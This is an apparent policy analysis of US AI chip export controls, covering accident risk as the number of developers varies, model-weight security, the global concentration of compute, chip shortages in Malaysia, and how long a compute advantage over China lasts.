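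A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security left out the safety reasons when it explained its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, referring instead to the United States' "technological superiority" and the security benefits of American leadership in AI. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau again cited misuse, listing more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The list covers things a hostile state might do on purpose, but not a developer losing control of its own model.

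Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the controls. She said hostility to China was one of the few things people in Washington shared, so they could support a policy that hurt China without deciding how to judge its success. The lack of a clear goal matters when officials decide whether to allow a particular sale. Someone worried about accidents might object to selling a huge cluster to a new German developer, while someone worried only about China would probably approve the sale.

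### The number of developers and the risk of an accident

Suppose each frontier developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all of *n* developers get through the year safely is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the yearly risk is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing serious harm in any year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 3% with three developers and 14% with fifteen. Over ten years, the chances would be about 26% and 78%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure, but if the real figure were close to 1%, having three developers instead of fifteen would prevent a great deal of expected harm.

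However, the risks are unlikely to be independent. Frontier developers use similar chips and training methods, read the same research and hire one another's staff, so a hidden flaw in a common method could affect all of them at once. If such a flaw accounted for half of each developer's risk, the total yearly risk would be 2% with three developers and just under 8% with fifteen. If it accounted for all of each developer's risk, the total would be 1% regardless of the number of developers.

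Having fewer developers could also make each one riskier. Three companies racing one another might skip tests they would otherwise run. They might also split the chips that fifteen would have shared, so each could train models with five times as much compute. If either effect raised each company's risk to about 5%, the three together would be as dangerous as fifteen developers at 1% each.

| Assumption | Three developers | Fifteen developers |
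|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 1% each | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| Half of each developer's risk common to all | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| All of the risk common | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Independent risks of 5% each for the three, 1% each for the fifteen | 14.3% | 14.0% |

A small group would not necessarily race harder than a large one. Fifteen companies would also compete, and three could monitor one another more easily. But the controls may add to the rivalry between countries, since China's government can see that the United States intends to stay ahead, which gives China more reason to hurry.

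Export controls are also an indirect way to limit the number of developers. The United States already has several, and no export rule prevents another American company from becoming one. In the independent case, preventing a fifteenth developer from starting would lower the yearly risk from 14.0% to 13.1%. That reduction is worthwhile, but it would be the same whether the developer was in Riyadh, Delhi or California. The argument for limiting foreign developers is therefore also a reason to consider limiting American ones.

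### Whether a lead gives time for safety work

A country with a one-year lead could spend six months testing a model and still be ahead. But companies decide when to release their models, and they also compete with others in their own country. An American lead over China gives OpenAI no lead over Google. A national lead would provide time for safety work only if the leading companies agreed to wait or their government made them, and export controls don't bring about either.

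In its April 2025 submission supporting the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic argued for an American lead in AI mainly on grounds of national interest. It predicted that the first nation to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", and it wanted American firms to build the new data centres in America. It also gave a safety reason, reporting that in its tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon, although it still made several critical errors.

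To show that the controls worked, Anthropic cited an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI. American developers were increasing the compute they used for training fivefold each year, while Chinese developers were increasing theirs threefold. At those rates, the gap between them would grow by a factor of 4.6 in three years. But Anthropic dated the Chinese slowdown from late 2021, and the United States introduced its controls on AI chips in October 2022, so the controls cannot have started the slowdown.

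Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy. It competes with DeepSeek, and national caps would have made it harder for new competitors to appear in about 120 other countries. The caps might also have hurt Anthropic by limiting the chips available near its foreign customers. Its commercial interest doesn't make it wrong, but its test results and Epoch's figures deserve more weight than its forecast of who will win.

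RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* expects something closer to a marathon than a sprint, with countries competing to spread AI through their economies. If so, there may be no decisive moment for a lead to protect. A large lead could also be dangerous. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued in 2025 that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means that could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". If they are right, a government that uses export controls to pull far ahead might provoke an attack before its researchers could use the extra time.

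### Keeping model weights from thieves

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. Fewer sites are easier to guard, but companies may not choose the safest ones if the government lets them decide. CSIS notes that cloud companies tend to build where electricity is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that these places may be hard to protect from the Chinese government.

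The government can respond by limiting where companies put their models or by requiring them to guard the models well. The Diffusion Rule did some of both. Its security conditions for approved companies included FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. Tier 1 companies that were not validated end users also had to meet the Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions for storing model weights in Tier 2 countries. Officials were therefore willing to accept a well-guarded site in a Tier 2 country such as Malaysia.

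That weakens the security argument for keeping the chips in a few countries, because the government can demand good security almost anywhere. The conditions also applied only to exported weights, so a developer that kept its models in California did not have to meet them. The bureau then removed the control on weights in November 2026. US export rules still restrict the chips, but no longer include these security conditions for the models trained on them.

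### Denying dangerous tools to terrorists and criminals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a separate policy, nonproliferation, to keep catastrophic tools from terrorists and other malicious actors indefinitely. Toner summarises its three parts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread, developers would guard the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make the models less helpful to attackers. The policy did not depend on the United States staying ahead of China.

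Toner agrees that the danger is real but thinks an indefinite ban would fail. She distinguishes a policy aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from one aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Only a few organisations can afford to build the best models, so governments can hope to keep track of those organisations. A fixed capability gets cheaper to build every year, so governments trying to restrict it would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

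The thresholds in the US rules are too high to do much about a small group that already has a dangerous model. Toner's example is someone with eight AI chips in a basement. Eight H100s come to about 126,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the computing power that a data centre may supply to Chinese customers without a licence under the November 2026 rule. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single Tier 2 buyer could have imported enough chips for more than 200 such machines every year without a licence. The bureau gave help for non-experts as a reason for the rule, but limits this high could only affect who trained a dangerous model in the first place. Even then, the developer could publish the model, because the bureau exempted open-weight models.

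Toner would instead use the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Once a leading model can help with a dangerous task, everyone knows roughly what criminals will soon be able to do. Before then, power companies can repair their systems, laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. Toner supports modest measures to lengthen the delay, such as waiting before releasing an open version of a new model.

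*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case, arguing that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply and also blocks beneficial uses. Lennart Heim, one of the co-authors, also sees compute as a point of leverage. These views are compatible, since a government can slow the spread of AI while preparing for it. Another objection is the effort a permanent ban would require. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that enforcing limits on nuclear weapons, for which enriched uranium is a genuine physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

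Toner's objection applies to only part of the safety case. She thinks export controls are much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build the largest clusters, and she is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control. She also admits that the delay could be too short. Repairing every hospital's computers might take five years, and attackers might have the tools in one. Still, if the controls can only delay misuse, much depends on whether governments use the delay to build defences, and whether countries without frontier models get enough warning to do the same.

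### Abuse by the states that hold the chips

The calculation of accident risk leaves out what governments might do deliberately. A country with a "decisive strategic advantage" could break into other states' networks, dictate terms of trade or withhold AI services, and those states might have no effective way to resist. An Indonesian could accept every argument about accidents and still think an American monopoly was the greater danger to Indonesia.

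The safety case also depends on what kind of states are chosen. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner discussed the reported plan to send hundreds of thousands of new Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, where the government bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. Companies often defend such sales by saying that China would otherwise make the same offer, but Toner thinks this claim doesn't match what China can produce. American companies would receive four fifths of the chips, as defenders of the plan can point out, but the machines would still be within reach of the Emirati police. Approving that arrangement makes it hard to justify caps on Poland as a way to keep powerful AI in careful hands.

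Guaranteeing other countries access to frontier models could make concentration more acceptable. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a bargain in which the United States would guarantee access in return for commitments on safety and security, but it warns that many governments no longer see Washington as a credible long-term partner. The order that cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 probably added to their doubts.

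### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies, while its researchers were testing unreleased models in recent months. The mathematics of these methods is itself at fault, so software companies cannot solve the problem by correcting a programming error. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

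Both companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks and gathers foreign intelligence, called for an immediate move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

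This is good evidence for the argument about time. Before criminals learned how to attack them, banks, governments and software companies learned that they needed to hurry. If a criminal group or a secretive government had found the weaknesses first, the first warning might have been a theft. But the outcome depended on the AI companies' decision to report the weaknesses, and a careful developer in France or India could have done the same.

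The companies expect others to gain this knowledge before long. They warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and two developers had already found weaknesses independently. The disclosure therefore fits Toner's adaptation buffer better than the hope of confining dangerous knowledge to a few states indefinitely. It also shows a benefit of having more than one capable developer, since a second team looking for flaws makes it more likely that someone responsible will find them early.

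Other states depended on what Washington chose to tell them. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He referred questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners. A government without a briefing could still follow the public advice and adopt the new standards, but would not know which of its systems were weakest and needed replacing first.

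This dependence is more uncomfortable because the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, and weaknesses in other countries' encryption help it do that. There is no evidence that officials delayed the warning for this reason. But the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so other governments cannot check how long the United States knew before they did.

Having so few parties involved did not prevent confusion either. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting warnings in which the price of Bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the threat. When Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, tried to calm people on 5 December, he said the companies must act in the interest of "the American people and the world". He described the administration's guiding aim as the safety, security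 and prosperity of the American people.

The United States could reduce other countries' dependence by promising to brief their cyber agencies within a fixed time of any such discovery. Each briefing would make a leak more likely, so officials might reasonably start by saying which systems to replace while keeping the method of attack secret. Other governments would then have time to protect themselves, which is the main benefit the safety case offers countries without their own frontier developers.

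## How much of the concentration comes from the controls

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

That estimate dates from October 2026. In May 2025, Epoch AI measured large clusters by location and found that the United States had about three quarters of the total and China had 15%. The methods differ, so the lower 2026 figures do not mean that either share fell.

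China's share is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute, which implies roughly two million H100-equivalents in the country.

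### Owners, users and developers

Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share grew while most countries could buy chips without a US licence.

A country's companies and its territory can have very different positions in the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements. It links Swiss companies to nine elements, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. It links Vietnamese companies to one element and activity in Vietnam to four.

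Nobody outside the cloud companies knows who uses all these chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could have remote access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than four times what China has at home, so the share of chips located in a country may be a poor measure of the share it uses.

Frontier model development is the most concentrated of all. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. The rest of the world has 18% of the chips but does almost none of this training.

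### The Oxford count of cloud regions

For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins studied where developers could rent AI chips. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of three large American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three large Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). The companies had 187 "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centres, in 39 countries and territories. For each region the researchers recorded which Nvidia chips a customer could rent.

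| Group | Best Nvidia chips for rent, October 2023 | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | H100 in the United States, A100 in China | 2 |
| "Compute North" | A100 or H100, suited to training | 15 |
| "Compute South" | V100, from 2017, better suited to running finished models | 13 |
| "Compute Desert" | None | All others |

Eight of the nine regions that offered H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

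The count came 15 months before the Diffusion Rule, whose tiers broadly matched the distribution that already existed. Of the 18 partners in Tier 1, 11 were in the Compute North. Taiwan, which makes the chips, had only V100s for rent, and the six companies offered no AI chips in Belgium, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway or Spain. India, Israel and Singapore had A100s, but the rule put them in Tier 2.

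The researchers counted regions rather than chips because cloud companies keep the number of chips secret. By this measure China was ahead, with 27 regions that had AI chips against 22 in the United States. The count left out Google's own chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. The ten experts the researchers interviewed generally thought that an American region would have more chips of a given type than a region elsewhere, so chips are probably distributed more unequally than regions.

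In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) repeated the exercise with nine cloud companies that have about 70% of the world market, and also considered the nationality of the data centres' owners and of the chip designers. They found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. That is up from 17 in the earlier study, although some of the increase may come from adding three companies.

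According to the same article, only 26 of the 132 regions were in the United States, 22 were in China and 27 were in the European Union. But The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132, so at least 61 American-run regions were abroad.

### Causes other than the controls

The controls affected China. In 2023, none of the six companies offered the H100 there, or the weaker versions Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. But as Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, the controls cannot explain why most other countries also had older chips. Nvidia was free to sell H100s to a data centre in Chile or Brazil.

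The researchers suggest two other explanations. New chips may simply reach the United States first because Nvidia's sales network is strongest there, in which case other countries should catch up. Or cloud companies may have put their biggest clusters in the United States because the first large group of AI developers was there. A developer in São Paulo can send a training job to Virginia with little loss of performance, so demand in Brazil does not necessarily lead to a large cluster there. Voice assistants and similar services work better when the chips are close to the user, which would explain why older chips have spread more evenly. If economies of scale are the main cause, the concentration could last even without controls. The increase from 17 to 24 places supports the first explanation, but the American share of 72% suggests the second matters more for the total.

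Private investment also strengthens the American position. It reached $285.9 billion for AI in the United States in 2025, about 23 times China's total, according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in Shimabukuro 2026). That comparison leaves out China's large state spending. Egan puts investment through China's national chip fund at close to $100 billion. But few companies or governments can match American spending when, as Epoch AI reports, global capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

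The biggest spenders are also American. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the decline of Britain, Germany and Japan as leading supercomputing countries to the dominance of large American companies. Skilled staff gather around the same companies. Egan expects compute and progress in AI to reinforce each other. The controls on China therefore add to a lead that has other causes, and nobody can say exactly how much of the concentration comes from the controls.

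If electricity alone determined where companies built data centers, less of the world's compute would be in the United States. American developers struggle to get permits and power for very large sites, while the Gulf states have plenty of energy and capital. CSIS also describes a proposed 4.75-gigawatt campus in Brazil next to an idle three-gigawatt substation.

### What the caps would have changed

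The Diffusion Rule cannot have caused the distribution of AI capability in 2025 and 2026. The government never enforced it, and according to CSIS, most AI data-centre capacity was already in Tier 1 countries when the rule appeared.

An unenforced rule can still affect behaviour if buyers expect it to take effect. In March 2025, two months before the compliance date, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia, 366% more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware links the surge partly to buyers stocking up ahead of the rule. At CSIS's price of $25,000 per H100, $1.87 billion would buy at most 75,000 chips, one and a half times Malaysia's three-year allocation. The expected cap may therefore have briefly increased the flow of chips to a Tier 2 country.

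Most of the 120 Tier 2 countries would probably not have reached the caps if the government had enforced them, because they had no plans for large AI data centres. CSIS counted only four Tier 2 countries with more than one gigawatt of planned AI capacity, compared with nine of the 18 Tier 1 partners. A national allocation of H100s would have used about 70 megawatts, so those four countries planned far more capacity than their allocations would have used.

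| Country | Planned capacity reported by CSIS | Multiple of the 70 MW allocation |
|---|---|---|
| India | About 3,000 MW nationally | 43 |
| Malaysia | About 1,700 MW designed for advanced Nvidia chips by 2027 | 24 |
| Indonesia | Up to 500 MW at one campus | 7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 406 MW at G42's sites | 6 |
| Brazil | More than 350 MW at one São Paulo campus | 5 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some of this capacity was for ordinary computing and approved companies could have filled part of it outside the national allocation. But they show which countries the rule would have made a difference to. The caps would have had little effect on the present distribution of chips and much more on where companies built next.

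The controls might not have reduced the world's total data center capacity. SemiAnalysis expected companies to build more in Tier 1 countries and to hand sites planned for Tier 2 countries to large American cloud companies.

### Malaysia's data centres

Malaysia had about 100 megawatts of data centres in 2023, and CSIS expected it to have about 3,500 by 2027. Some of the demand probably came from Singapore, across the strait from the Malaysian state of Johor. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 after projections showed they could use 12% of its electricity by 2030, and has since allowed only modest growth. Nvidia also formed a $4.3 billion partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL to build supercomputers and offer cloud services.

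Chinese companies were another large source of demand. CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to lease 628 megawatts by 2027, or 18% of the national total. DayOne, a data-centre company formerly called GDS, was adding 415 megawatts by 2026, much of it for ByteDance.

American controls helped create demand for chips in Malaysia, because ByteDance could rent chips there that it could not import into China. The controls spread chips to a new country, which reduced concentration by location.

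The projection of 3,500 megawatts for Malaysia in 2027 was ambitious. It was about 75% more than the combined capacity of Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which the property consultancy JLL put at nearly 2,000 megawatts in an estimate reported by Breached.Company.

Data-centre construction was still booming in the autumn of 2026. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese companies investing billions of dollars in huge data centres and straining local resources. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). That total includes money for sites that are not yet running, so it does not show that the country is on course for 3,500 megawatts.

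Not all the chips that enter Malaysia stay there. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Counting chips by their first destination therefore overstates Malaysia's share.

The clearest sign of controls slowing the boom came in November 2026. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. The United States announced its new licence requirement for Malaysia three days later, so the banks were reacting to the smuggling investigation and the prospect of controls. They may resume lending once they see how officials handle applications. If they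 do not, the number of refused licences will greatly understate the effect on Malaysia, because nobody applies for chips for a data centre that is never built.

### Why a shortage of chips matters

When chips are plentiful, refusing a sale to a Malaysian company leaves that company with fewer chips and everyone else with as many as before. But in 2026 demand exceeds supply (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026), so Nvidia can sell those chips to another customer. That customer is usually American, because American companies buy most AI chips.

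Suppose the United States refuses sales of 100,000 H100-equivalents to Malaysian companies. If the chips go to other buyers in proportion to the chips they already own, the world's total compute stays the same, and the five largest American cloud companies get about 71,000 of them. The gap between those five and the Malaysian companies then widens by about 171,000 chips, compared with 100,000 if Nvidia had not made the chips.

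The US conditions for selling H200s to China reflect competition for chips. The sales must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

We can use the same reasoning to estimate roughly how much the controls on China have added to the American share. Suppose the supply of chips was fixed and China would have obtained two or three times its present 10% without the controls. Suppose also that the extra chips would have come from all other countries in proportion to their shares. With China at 20%, the American share would be 72 × 80/90, or 64%.

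| Assumption | China | United States | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present shares | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| China with twice its share | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| China with three times its share | 30% | 56% | 14% |

Even if China had had three times as many chips, the United States would have had more than half of the total. Other countries would have had slightly fewer than they have now, because their companies would have had to compete with Chinese buyers. During a shortage, controls on China can therefore leave more chips for India or Poland as well as for the United States.

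The assumption of two or three times is only an illustration. US controls are also no longer the only limit on China's chip imports. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. They would add about 30% to the two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

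A shortage can also keep a buyer from getting chips even when it needs no licence. Microsoft can order far more chips than a new company in Johor, and pay for them sooner, so Nvidia has good commercial reasons to serve Microsoft first. Lifting the controls on Malaysia would therefore help the Johor company less in 2026 than in a year when chips were easy to buy.

### How to measure the controls' own effect

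A fair estimate would compare the present distribution of AI capability with the one that would have existed without the controls. Researchers would need to know how many chips buyers in each country wanted and could pay for, which licences officials refused or delayed, and where the chips went instead. They would also need separate figures for where chips are located, who owns them and who uses them, because the controls can affect each differently. Only the cloud companies have the rental records needed to measure use.

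The November 2026 rule provides a natural comparison. Brazil and Malaysia now need licences, while Chile and India do not. Researchers could compare growth in chip imports before and after 19 November:

Estimated effect = (growth in Malaysia after − growth before) − (growth in India after − growth before)

If Malaysia's yearly growth fell from 100% to 40% while India's fell from 100% to 80%, the estimated effect would be a loss of 40 percentage points.

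This method has several pitfalls here. The US government chose the five countries because it suspected diversion, so smuggling investigations might have slowed their growth even without the rule. Buyers may also have stocked up before the rule, or stopped ordering when the banks stopped lending, so the baseline should be a period well before November. American companies are exempt from the new licence for these countries, so imports could stay level while ownership moved from Malaysian companies to American ones. If chips refused to Malaysia went to India, the rule would raise India's growth, and the formula would overstate Malaysia's loss.

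## How long an advantage in computing power lasts

A country with few chips can usually reach today's best AI capabilities eventually, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. By then, countries with more chips will usually have built better models. Whether export controls create a lasting compute hierarchy, a ranking of states by how much advanced compute they may obtain, depends on how long countries with fewer chips must wait to match a given capability and whether that wait is getting longer.

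### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of falling costs. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The "performance effect" is that any given budget buys better performance, including the largest budget. In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars, the available hardware (*f*ₕ) turns the dollars into operations, and the available algorithms (*f*ₐ) turn the operations into performance:

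performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Better chips and better algorithms help everyone who can get them, so the biggest spender stays ahead while others reach its old position.

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. But in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, after reportedly spending up to $100 million on it. Better methods and higher spending had taken OpenAI well beyond the 2020 level of performance that Mosaic could offer cheaply.

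A lead is worth less where performance has a practical ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. But a small lead can be worth a great deal in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster system takes the profit, and the same may be true of attacking and defending computer networks.

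### The lag formula

Suppose a leader has just reached some capability, a follower has *k* times less compute, and the cost of that capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower can afford it after *t* years, when *g*ᵗ = *k*. Therefore:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

If costs fall threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute waits ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years. With a hundredth, it waits 4.2 years. Because the wait grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, even severe restrictions delay a follower for a limited time. Halving its compute adds less than eight months.

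Threefold a year is a reasonable figure for *g*. Mosaic's tenfold saving in two years equals a factor of 3.2 a year. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. Egan's estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months gives a factor of 2.8 a year from algorithms alone. Chips also doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, which raises the total to about 4. A country under a fixed TPP cap would get only the 2.8 from algorithms, because faster chips use up the cap sooner. All these estimates predate 2026, when progress appears to have sped up.

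The formula assumes that the follower's compute stays the same. If that compute grows by a factor of *h* each year, the wait becomes ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *h*), which is much shorter if the follower is buying chips quickly.

| Follower's disadvantage (*k*) | Wait with fixed compute, *g* = 2.8 | Wait if its compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
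| 25 times | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.6 years | 3.2 years |

The formula also leaves out skill and data, and it measures how long a follower takes to reach a fixed capability, not how long it takes to catch up with a leader that keeps improving. The wait is longer if the leader keeps its methods secret and shorter if the follower can copy the leader's models, whether by downloading published weights, stealing unpublished ones or using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

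### How far behind Chinese models are

China has about 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States has 72%, so the ratio *k* is about 7. With fixed compute, China would be 1.9 years behind. If Chinese developers' training compute continues to triple each year, as in the Epoch AI figures that Anthropic cited in 2025, the lag falls to 11 months. National shares are only a rough guide to how much compute one developer can use for one model, but the result is close to current estimates. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap could be up to nine months and lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

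Test scores suggest a smaller gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend.

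Harder tests show a larger gap. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which evaluated an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5 (InternetUA, *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися*, 2026).

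The results are compatible because a percentage gap in scores does not measure time. Once most leading models can do most of the tasks in a test, their scores are close, and only harder tasks separate them. A ministry using a model to summarise documents would notice little difference between Kimi K3 and an American model, but a cyber-defence agency would notice a large one. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, any country that relies on downloaded models faces the same gap.

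### Chinese chip production

China is much further behind in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s, or about 25 times as much. Huawei's output would still add more than 40% to the AI computing power in China, which was roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

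Much of that output depends on foreign parts that will be hard to replace. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards. Only 240,000 use the Chinese equivalent, and the other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

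Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so this shortage should ease, but export controls on lithography machines will continue to hold back the processors. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own equivalent machines until after 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, it thinks Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most about a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will remain about four years behind in both chip performance and total output until 2030.

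Huawei is trying to compensate by connecting more chips. Its next system links 8,192 of them, although distant chips communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones. The company has also brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Software remains a weakness. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek could not complete the training and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers may solve such problems faster because they have few alternatives. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) mentions a strong Chinese model released in June that its developer reportedly trained on domestic chips.

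Smuggling has not narrowed the gap by much. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Without them, China's disadvantage would have been one and a half times as large, which would add two to five months to the wait in the formula. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

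### Compute for running models

A follower that catches up in training may still lack the chips to run its model as widely as the leader does. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a country can run about a tenth as many copies of the same model at the same speed. It would have fewer AI agents writing software, searching for flaws in its networks or working on new drugs. The lag formula does not account for this shortage.

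Open weights do not remove the advantage of having more computing power. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued in July that the high cost of running a model as large as Kimi K3, together with the extra tokens it uses, largely cancels out its low price. Sacks was defending the administration's policy, but his point about size is sound, because a bigger model needs more memory and more arithmetic for each answer, whoever paid to train it. Pilz and colleagues note that owners of large amounts of compute could keep an advantage in defence even where performance has reached a ceiling, because they can run more copies of a model or run them faster.

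### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now do part of the work of AI research, which could make a lead last longer. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

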